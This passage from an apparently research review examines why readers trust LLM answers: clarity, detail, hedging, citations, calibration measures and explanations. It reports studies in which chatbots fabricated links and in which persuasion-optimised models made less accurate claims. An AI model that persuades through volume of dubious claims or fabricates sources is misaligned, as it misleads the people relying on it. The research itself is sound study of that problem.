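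There is much firmer evidence that people tend to find a statement truer if they have seen it before, probably because familiar statements are easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimates an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This effect could matter when a chatbot restates a claim or repeats one the reader has seen elsewhere. It doesn't explain why someone would trust a clear answer on an unfamiliar subject at first reading.

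Clear prose also differs from bright ink because it can be a legitimate reason for belief. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to understand and may deserve a higher truth rating. But people notice the ease more than its cause, so they may judge an answer coherent when it is only well laid out. Experiments with coloured text make this plausible, but they can't show how much a chatbot's wording matters.

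### Detail as a sign of knowledge

Detail is often evidence of knowledge, since someone who saw an event or does a job can usually supply particulars. In a 1989 study, the psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus gave mock jurors trial summaries in which a witness either described minor events in general terms or added trivial details, such as which items someone had picked up in a shop. The details affected judgments of guilt even when they had nothing to do with the culprit. Jurors apparently inferred that a witness who remembered such details had a good memory in general. That inference is reasonable for a witness but less reliable for an LLM, which may state a fee correctly and guess the deadline in the same answer.

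Each added detail is another chance to be wrong. Suppose an answer contains five details, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is about 77%. Yet people can judge a more detailed account to be more likely. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second event is less probable, because every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. But the earthquake makes the story easier to imagine, and people who read about it gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

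Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) studied the effects of detail and knowledge together in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They asked students to list facts about preserving the environment and things they had done to help, then divided 120 of them into three groups according to how much they listed. A week or two later, each student read an interview with a graduate student who argued against preservation. His three arguments were either strong, with support from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, with support from people such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80. The long ones contained more detail but essentially the same information. Afterwards, the students gave their own opinions on a 15-point scale, where a higher number means less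 support for preservation:

| How much students listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| A moderate amount | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| A lot | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Longer arguments were significantly more persuasive only among students who listed little knowledge about the environment, and stronger arguments only among those who listed a lot. The heuristic-systematic model predicts this pattern, but the differences between the groups in these effects were not significant (p < .07 for strength and p < .17 for length). Wood and colleagues measured knowledge instead of assigning it, so the students who listed more may have been persuaded differently because they cared more about the environment.

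The students who listed little could still tell the strong arguments from the weak ones. They rated the strong ones about 10.5 out of 15 for validity and the weak ones about 6.4, much as other students did, yet their opinions moved at least as far after the weak ones. Length changed these students' opinions but made no detectable difference to how valid the arguments seemed. Across all groups, it also made the speaker seem slightly more expert. The students rated the arguments only after giving their opinions, so being asked about validity may have prompted them to look more closely. If the same happens with AI answers, asking readers whether an answer is well supported could make them seem more discerning than they were when they first read it.

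### Cues on a screen

In the early 2000s, B. J. Fogg and colleagues at Stanford asked more than 2,500 people to compare the credibility of websites and comment on their choices. The site's appearance came up in nearly half of the comments, more often than any other feature. Fogg's explanation is that people must first notice a feature, and its effect on credibility then depends on how they interpret it. Readers of the parking answer can easily notice its layout but not the error in the deadline.

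S. Shyam Sundar's 2008 MAIN model extends the idea of heuristics to features of technology. The name stands for modality (such as text or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Any of these can trigger a mental shortcut. For example, someone may assume that a machine is objective because it has no opinions. Liao and Sundar applied this approach to AI systems in 2022. According to Łajewska and Balog's summary, people learn whether a system is trustworthy from trust cues in its interface, documentation or explanations, and misleading cues can create misplaced trust.

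Some people who use AI for news judge an answer by the outlets it cites. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article, reports on interviews that Nick Hagar of Northwestern University and colleagues held with 20 of these users. Participants said they scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking on the links. Some reasoned that because they could trust CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it. This reasoning holds only if CNN reported the claim. In a separate experiment by Columbia's Tow Center, chatbots misattributed quotes and fabricated links. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people tended to trust answers with references, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references.

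### Why the shortcut can be reasonable

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that ease of processing and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Clarity is a good sign of accuracy only to the extent that it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

Suppose half of the answers to a hard question are right. Human writers are clear in 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, because people who understand a subject tend to explain it better. A model is clear in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. These numbers are invented, as are the resulting counts for 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each:

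| | Human writers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and right | 80 | 95 |
| Clear and wrong | 40 | 90 |
| Chance that a clear answer is right | 80 ÷ 120 = 67% | 95 ÷ 185 = 51% |
| Chance that an unclear answer is right | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 5 ÷ 15 = 33% |

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same results in terms of odds:

odds that a clear answer is right = odds before reading it × (share of right answers that are clear ÷ share of wrong answers that are clear)

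For human writers, the term in brackets is 2, so clarity turns even odds into 2 to 1. Clarity barely changes the odds for the model, because the term is about 1.06.

A reader who applies the rule they learned from human writers to the model will be 67% sure of each clear answer, although only 51% of those answers are right. Because nearly all of the model's answers are clear, the reader's average confidence across all 200 will be about 64%, although half are wrong. With human writers, the same rule gives an average confidence of exactly 50%, so the reader had good reason to adopt it.

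The overconfidence shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If 90% of its answers were right, a clear answer would have a 90.5% chance of being right, and a reader who knew the 90% figure but kept the old rule would be about 95% sure. Clarity would still barely help them find the wrong answers.

People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to do this, but participants found it harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Motivated readers can also judge how good a cue is. In a study that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students whom a new exam policy would affect were swayed more by a poll of 1,000 students than by a poll of ten, while unaffected students responded to both polls alike. However,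 these students knew each poll's size, whereas a chatbot doesn't show its users how often its clear answers are wrong.

Experience may not teach users this either, because they learn only from the errors they notice. About two thirds of the LLM users in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they had encountered a hallucination, a plausible but false output. More than half of those users said they recognized it by its poor content, such as inconsistent answers. Users miss convincing errors that nobody checks, so they can come to believe that wrong answers usually look wrong.

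### Other possible explanations

If people rate a clear version of an answer as more trustworthy than a cluttered version with the same facts, they may have inferred accuracy from clarity, or they may have had another reason.

Readers may judge accuracy by presentation because of a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating, even for qualities the person hasn't assessed. This may have happened in Chaiken's first experiment, where students who read that the administrator enjoyed working with undergraduates rated him as more likable, but also as more expert, trustworthy and unbiased. The effect of length in Wood and colleagues' experiment fits a halo less well, because longer arguments made the speaker seem more expert without making the arguments seem more valid. It is also hard to explain the prostate cancer survey by a halo from clarity, because the chatbots' lead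 over physicians was smallest for clarity and largest for apparent accuracy. A halo from another quality, such as thoroughness, could still explain that result.

Researchers could use feedback to test whether people trust clear answers because they treat clarity as evidence of accuracy or because of a halo effect, in which an answer that is pleasant to read seems more accurate. They could show people a series of answers from one system and reveal after each whether it was right, with clear answers right no more often than cluttered ones. People who had treated clarity as evidence should gradually come to trust both kinds of answer equally. A halo effect should lead people to keep trusting the clear answers more, because those answers would still be more pleasant to read.

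Paid participants may also put little effort into a survey. If they click at random, their trust in accurate and inaccurate answers will look more alike, which could be mistaken for evidence of the weak form of the claim. Random clicking can't produce a consistent preference for clear answers. Skimming can, but both theories predict this of unmotivated readers, so it is unclear whether people would do the same when more was at stake. Researchers could test this by offering a large bonus for correct judgments and giving only some participants a link to the council's rules. If the bonus removes the preference for clarity even without the link, participants could already judge the content but hadn't tried. If it removes the preference only with the link, they also needed the rules to judge the content.

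Finally, when researchers ask participants which answer they trust, some may name the one they find more useful. The worker in Łajewska and Balog's study who preferred a response because it named practical resources may have taken these as a sign of knowledge, or may just have wanted the resources. Interviews suggest that many people separate usefulness from trust when they have time to explain themselves, a distinction that a single question about trust could easily miss. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) watched 27 people think aloud as they searched for health information in 2024. Participants valued ChatGPT for its clarity and speed, even when they doubted its accuracy. All 20 people in Hagar's interviews preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, although Hagar said they knew the answers were imperfect.

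Both sets of interviews, like Łajewska and Balog's experiment, recorded what people said about AI answers but did not ask them to bet on whether an answer was true. A bet would test belief more directly. One group could read a clear version of the parking answer and another a cluttered version, both with the wrong 30-day limit, and participants could earn money by correctly judging whether the limit was true. The usefulness of the other steps would not affect the bet. If more readers of the clear version bet that the limit was true, clarity made people more likely to believe it. If both groups bet alike but readers of the clear version still reported more trust, their higher ratings probably reflected usefulness or a good general impression.

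## Isolating the effect of clarity, detail, actionability and confident wording

To find out which feature increases trust, researchers have to change one feature and keep the rest of the answer the same, including its mistakes. Asking people to bet on the wrong 30-day limit would test clarity well because both versions of the answer would contain the same facts. Most comparisons of real answers, such as the one between GPT-3's medical advice and the doctors', lack this control.

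Researchers can test two features together by combining every level of one with every level of the other. For the parking question, they could write a plain and a detailed answer that both give the wrong limit, then write each in a hedged tone ("I think you may have 30 days") and a confident one. If they randomly assign each reader one of the four versions, about half the readers at each level of detail get the hedged tone, so tone can't explain a difference in trust between detailed and plain answers. The design also shows whether detail matters more in one tone than in the other.

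Detail remains hard to isolate because a detailed answer contains facts that a plain one lacks, and some of those facts are good reasons to believe it. For example, if a resident already knows that a permit costs £45, an answer that gives the correct fee is some evidence that the source is reliable. Trusting detailed answers more is a mistake only if detail raises trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones. Average trust doesn't show whether this happens, so researchers also need to measure how closely readers' confidence tracks accuracy.

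### Two measures of well-placed confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort answers into groups by how confident the reader was, such as 60–80% and 80–100%, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the total number of answers. In group m, nₘ is the number of answers, confₘ is their average confidence, and accₘ is the share that are right. An ECE of 0 means average confidence matched accuracy in every group.

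The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer got more confidence:

AUC = (1 ÷ (R × W)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Cᵢ is the confidence in right answer i, and Cⱼ is the confidence in wrong answer j. I is 1 when the right answer got more confidence and 0 otherwise, but researchers usually count a tie as a half. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

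Suppose a resident judges four answers about permits (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Yes |
| B | 85% | No |
| C | 75% | Yes |
| D | 65% | No |

Her average confidence is 90% for A and B and 70% for C and D, but only half of the answers in each group are right, so her ECE is ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.30. In three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, she was more confident in the right one (A over B, A over D and C over D), so her AUC is 0.75.

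Suppose longer versions of the same answers raise her confidence in each by four points. Her ECE rises to 0.34, but her AUC stays at 0.75. The extra text has made her more overconfident without helping her distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If it had instead helped her notice the mistake in B and cut her confidence in that answer to 70%, her AUC would have risen to 1.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Half the answers here are right, so a resident who says "50%" every time would have an ECE of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5. Her ratings would match the system's overall accuracy without helping her decide which answers to check.

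### Length without better judgment

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) used both measures to test the effects of an answer's length and stated certainty. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that varied widely in difficulty for the models, which got between 50% and 63% of them right.

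In the main experiment, 179 people judged how likely the answers were to be right. The models wrote each answer in nine styles, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The long versions gave a full explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. The short ones gave a brief explanation of 24 to 34 words. The bare ones gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words. Each person judged the answers to 40 questions and saw each answer in only one style.

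People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in bare answers. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. The data were 25 times more likely if confidence differed between long and short explanations than if it didn't, and over 100 times more likely if it differed between short explanations and bare answers. Bayes factors don't measure the size of a difference, so even a small difference can have a large Bayes factor.

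The extra confidence did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, which gave no reasons. The data were about four times as likely if there was no difference between the two as if there was one (a Bayes factor of 0.23).

Both values are so close to 0.5 partly because the experiment assigned the statements of certainty without regard to accuracy. People could easily have less confidence in a right answer that began "I am not sure" than in a wrong one that began "I am sure". This way of assigning the statements affected all three lengths alike, so the comparison between them is fair, but it may have hidden a small benefit of longer explanations.

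Stated certainty clearly raised people's confidence in an answer. For all three models, people were more confident in "somewhat sure" answers than in "not sure" ones, and more confident still in "sure" ones, with a Bayes factor above 100 each time. These statements were uninformative here, but people had no way of knowing that. They were right to take them seriously, since a person who says "I'm not sure" is usually less reliable on that point.

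However, the explanations differed in their reasoning as well as their wording. On a question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity in each version. When told to sound unsure at length, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to be sure and brief, it wrote that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is true of momentum but not of velocity. A reader who knew some physics could therefore have reacted to the reasoning as well as the tone. The bare answers avoid this problem because they contain no reasoning.

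### What the model's own confidence could add

Readers might have done badly because the questions were too hard for anyone to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by comparing readers with the models themselves. For the multiple-choice questions, they read off how probable GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 considered the letter they chose. For the trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In a separate experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations, without any instruction about length or certainty, and gave their own confidence in each answer:

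| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers. Readers' confidence was also less well calibrated than the models', mainly because, on the multiple-choice questions, readers overestimated how often the answers were right. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject more highly did not do detectably better than others.

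One remedy would be to match the wording to the model's confidence, using "I am not sure" when its probability is low and "I am sure" when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalyzing only the judgments from the main experiment in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's confidence. For all three models, readers' calibration and discrimination were both better in these judgments than with ordinary explanations.

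People followed the stated certainty as before, but it was now a fairly good guide to accuracy, so this result does not mean that they had become better at judging explanations. No one in the experiment used a system with matched wording. Real users might rely on the statements more once they found them informative, or stop noticing them after seeing them many times.

Matched wording also didn't improve people's own answers. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A reader who knows only that option A is doubtful still doesn't know whether to choose B, C or D, whereas a resident given a doubtful permit deadline can ring the council to check it.

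### Facts and tone in a single experiment

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied detail more directly, by changing how much evidence an answer offered. In the study, 304 people in the US judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, saw an AI response, and then judged them again. A low-detail response had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic. A high-detail response had at least two of each. Responses at both levels were hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("Undoubtedly"). For example, one hedged, low-detail response about the 2016 Olympics read "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil", followed by a reference to an encyclopedia.

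Detail made people more likely to switch sides, such as from "probably false" to "probably true". The coefficient for detail was 0.87, which multiplies the odds of switching, not the probability, by about 2.4. For example, a reader with a 40% chance of switching after a low-detail response would have about a 61% chance after a high-detail one. The coefficient applies strictly to hedged responses, which the analysis used as its baseline. Wu and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of detail differed in other tones, but they noted that detail and a neutral tone together had less effect than they expected.

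They also measured how far each person moved towards the AI's position, which captures changes too small to make someone switch sides. Detail added 3.72 points to this movement. (The paper gives the average movement as 11.6 points for both levels of detail, which must be a misprint for one of them. The averages for the three tones imply an overall average of about 13.1, so if 11.6 is right for low detail, the figure for high detail should be about 14.7.)

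Readers barely noticed that detail influenced them. When asked how much the AI had influenced their decision, they rated the influence of high-detail responses only about two to three points higher out of 100, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. An operator who asked users about this influence would probably conclude that extra citations and statistics hardly mattered.

Compared with a hedged tone, a neutral tone roughly doubled the odds that people switched sides (a coefficient of 0.76) and moved them 5.84 points further towards the AI's position. An emphatic tone moved them only 3.42 points further than a hedged one and did not detectably raise the odds of switching.

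This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that more certain wording always raised people's confidence in an answer, but the two experiments used different scales. Steyvers and colleagues' middle level, "I am somewhat sure", is still a hedge, whereas Wu and colleagues' middle level is a plain statement, to which their top level adds words like "undoubtedly". Both sets of results fit the idea that hedging a claim makes people believe it less, while insisting on it adds little to just stating it. Wu and colleagues noticed that their LLM hedged only when told to. If other chatbots do the same, their usual tone is already about as persuasive as a tone can be.

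The hedge may also have to be explicit, which could be why tone mattered so little in Denecke and Gabarron's study.

The published counts imply that people moved away from the AI's position in about 23% of the trials with hedged responses, compared with about 18% for each of the other tones. Many of these trials concerned factual claims, on which the AI was always correct. Hedging a correct answer can therefore leave a reader further from the truth, so a system that hedged everything to be safe would do some harm.

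The AI's factual answers were always correct, so the experiment shows that detail influences people but doesn't show that it can deceive them. The share of factual claims that participants judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they saw the AI's answers, and some participants may have changed their minds because the extra evidence was good. Testing whether detail can deceive would require attaching the same number of citations and statistics to wrong answers and seeing whether readers changed their minds as often.

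One exclusion rule may have slightly exaggerated the AI's influence. Wu and colleagues removed ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Since the AI was always right about those claims, the rule tended to remove people who had ignored the AI. Removing ten people out of more than 300 is unlikely to have changed the main results much.

### When more facts mean less accuracy

Much larger experiments on political persuasion measured accuracy as well as detail. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science* that year), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, on a 100-point scale. The outcome was therefore a change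 of opinion, not a trust rating.

The researchers randomly gave the LLM one of eight instructions. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and others suggested techniques such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction.

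Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in over 91,000 conversations. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 per conversation when instructed to provide facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

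The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another part of the study, a trained model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of those points. The chosen replies must also have been better in some other way, such as having more relevant facts or a clearer argument.

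The researchers had GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers assess the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The instructions and training methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. This is likely because a model runs out of facts it can state reliably. If it has to produce 25 claims about housing policy instead of eight, more of them will be guesses, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example.

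This result is more worrying than Wu and colleagues' because people changed their minds more when they heard less accurate claims. It still doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them. A conversation with 20 true claims and five false ones may persuade people more than one with eight true claims because of the 12 additional true ones. Even so, a listener who took a larger number of claims as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong.

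A follow-up limited how much the AI could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Even after the debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them, it moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to about 51 words per message and slowed it to about 92 seconds for each. Its conversations had about as many turns as before, so people leaving early didn't explain the change.

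The limit changed both length and speed, so it doesn't establish which mattered. Speed alone could make a chatbot seem more knowledgeable. The debaters' results suggest that adding a few facts has at most a modest effect. After training, the debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation (54% more) but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. At the earlier study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims should have added only about half a point, too little for this experiment to detect.

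These results may also overstate the effect of detail in a single answer. In the 2025 study, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In a conversation, a chatbot can choose facts that answer the person's particular objection, while a web page or an AI Overview is written without knowing what that objection is.

### Explanations that add reliance but not accuracy

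In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. The 320 participants saw the model's prediction and the same facts it had, such as the student's study time and absences. A quarter of them got no explanation. The others also read a short explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group. The explanations were similar in length and reading level, so they differed mainly in tone, although the extremely persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

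Explanations had no detectable effect on how often participants decided correctly. Marusich and colleagues expected persuasive explanations to make decisions worse, but the results didn't confirm this. However, participants followed the AI's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was smaller and could be due to chance, and the most persuasive explanations had no clear effect. In both this experiment and Wu and colleagues' test of emphatic wording, the plainer text worked at least as well as the more forceful text.

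When the AI is right about 70% of the time, following it more often should usually improve people's decisions. It didn't here, apparently because participants also followed more of its wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, this difference shrank because reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Marusich and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the result for overall accuracy.

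This result does agree with Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length, even though the conditions here should have made judging easier. Their participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge an answer about physics, while participants here had the relevant facts in front of them and learned after every decision whether they had been right. A plausible explanation of why a student would fail still did not help them recognise when the student had passed.

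### The weaker evidence on clarity and actionability

None of these experiments was designed to make an answer clearer or more actionable while keeping its facts the same. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) comes closest for clarity. In that study, 69 people with expertise in machine learning judged summaries of research papers. Each summary had three versions: the original by the paper's researchers, an edit of that original by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the same model wrote from the full paper. Editing can make a text clearer without changing what it says, but the model was told to follow a publisher's guidelines on length, sentences and content, so more than clarity could change.

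The readers did not find the edited versions significantly clearer. Among those who weren't told who had written what, the average scores on a scale from −2 to 2 were:

| | Original | Edited by the LLM | Written by the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Trust | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

Readers rated the edited summaries slightly higher than the originals for clarity and slightly lower for trust, but both differences are too small to mean much with so few readers. Since the editing may not have made the summaries clearer to readers, the experiment can't show whether better clarity would have raised trust.

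When the same readers saw all three versions together and chose one, they had no significant preference. By contrast, 55% of readers who knew who had written each version chose the edited one. They may have liked the idea of a human author with an AI editor more than the text. Some readers praised the edited versions for their clarity, but there were more complaints that these versions lacked substance, such as numerical comparisons. Smoother sentences may not easily sway experts who know what a good summary should contain.

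The other evidence on clarity comes from ratings and comments, such as those from readers in Shekar's study and programmers in Kabir's, and from the fluency experiments. Those experiments changed the colour of a sentence, not the wording of an explanation.

There is even less evidence on actionability. It consists of a comment by one of Łajewska and Balog's workers and a 2025 experiment in which Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how actionable answers were. Such evidence can show that people value an answer they can act on, but not that they think it is more accurate.

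Ratings of clarity are also weak evidence that clarity increases trust. Someone who already believes an answer may find it clearer, and another quality, such as good examples, may raise ratings of both clarity and trust through a halo effect.

A cleaner experiment would give three groups of readers the same facts about parking permits, including the same wrong deadline:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
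| Dense | Renewal, for which proof of address from the last three months and payment of £45 by card are prerequisites, is available on the council's permit page until 30 days after expiry. |
| Clear | You can renew on the council's permit page for up to 30 days after expiry. Renewal costs £45 by card and requires proof of address from the last three months. |
| Actionable | Find proof of address from the last three months. Go to the council's permit page within 30 days of expiry. Pay £45 by card. |

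Before measuring trust, the researchers would need to check that the versions differ as intended. They could time how long readers take to find the fee and to name the first step a resident should take. If readers find the fee equally fast in the clear and actionable versions but name the first step faster in the actionable one, the two versions differ in actionability but not in clarity. Readers could then bet on whether the 30-day limit is true. If more readers bet that it is true after reading the clear version than after reading the dense one, the researchers could attribute the difference to clarity. They could attribute any further increase with the actionable version to actionability.

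### Ranking the features

The features rank as follows by the strength of the evidence that each can change what people believe:

| Feature | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hedged wording | Lowered belief in randomised experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and Wu and colleagues | Telling a model to hedge can also change its reasons |
| 2. Length and detail | Raised confidence, switching or persuasion in the same two experiments and in Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Longer answers usually contain more information as well |
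| 3. Emphatic wording | Mixed results, with little or no gain over a plain statement | The studies define high confidence differently |
| 4. Clarity | Ratings and comments, and one editing experiment with no clear effect | The editing did not detectably improve clarity |
| 5. Actionability | Ratings and comments | Practical steps are also details |

Experiments isolate the effect of hedged wording better than the effect of detail, because researchers can add "I am not sure" to an answer and change almost nothing else. The experiments on detail had more participants and their results are about as consistent, but extra detail also gives readers more evidence, which may be a good reason to be persuaded. Steyvers and colleagues' results for length are the best sign that people trust longer answers more even when the extra text doesn't help them.

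The order reflects the quality of the evidence for each feature, not the size of its effect. Actionability could turn out to have the largest effect once someone varies it separately. For now, anyone comparing users' trust in two systems should first check whether one writes longer answers or hedges less, since either difference could raise its ratings without making it more accurate.

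## Choosing sources, explanations and warnings that help readers spot errors

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations raised readers' confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Designers add links, explanations and warnings as safeguards, but these can also change how much readers trust an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. An aid helps readers spot errors only if it lowers their trust in wrong answers more than in right ones, or raises their trust in right answers more than in wrong ones.

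Suppose readers accept 80% of a system's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones (these numbers are invented). A banner warning that AI can make mistakes lowers the rates to 60% and 50%. Readers now follow fewer wrong answers, but they also reject more right ones, and the gap between the two rates is still 10 points. If a link to the relevant rules changes the rates to 78% and 48% instead, the gap grows to 30 points. When people can only accept or reject an answer, this gap measures discrimination, and the AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap. The banner therefore leaves the AUC at 0.55, while the link raises it to 0.65. The banner might still be worth having where a wrong answer does great harm, but anything else that made people less willing to accept the system's answers would work as well.

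### Explanations and links

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to answer factual and mathematical questions in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, but changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

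This led to a larger experiment in August 2024 with 308 US adults. Each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with GPT-4o and made half of them wrong. An answer could come with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), three links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, both, or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but weren't supposed to search elsewhere, and they never learned whether Theta was right.

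| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap in points | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
| Found right answers well justified (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Found wrong answers well justified (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
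| Minutes per question | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.37 |

Without any aid, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, and rated the wrong ones as more actionable (2.91 out of 7 against 2.56). Kim and colleagues warn against generalising from this because they deliberately chose hard questions. They tried 32 questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. On questions like these, the wrong answer often sounds more plausible to begin with. This probably affected the actionability ratings too, because participants were rating whether the response helped them decide on their final answer, and a one-sentence response can do little to help except sound right.

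Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Readers rated the reasons for wrong answers about as good as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52). The gap became less negative, but Kim and colleagues don't list that change among their significant results.

Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful aid should, and this difference in effect was significant. Even with links, people agreed with about two thirds of the wrong answers, partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants clicked in only 26% of the cases where they could. People in the earlier, supervised study opened sources 64% of the time, so being watched may have made them more diligent.

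Participants also didn't know when to check, and clicked on links no more often for wrong answers than for right ones. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. This difference may just reflect more careful people clicking more. Nearly two thirds of the people who clicked still went along with the wrong answer.

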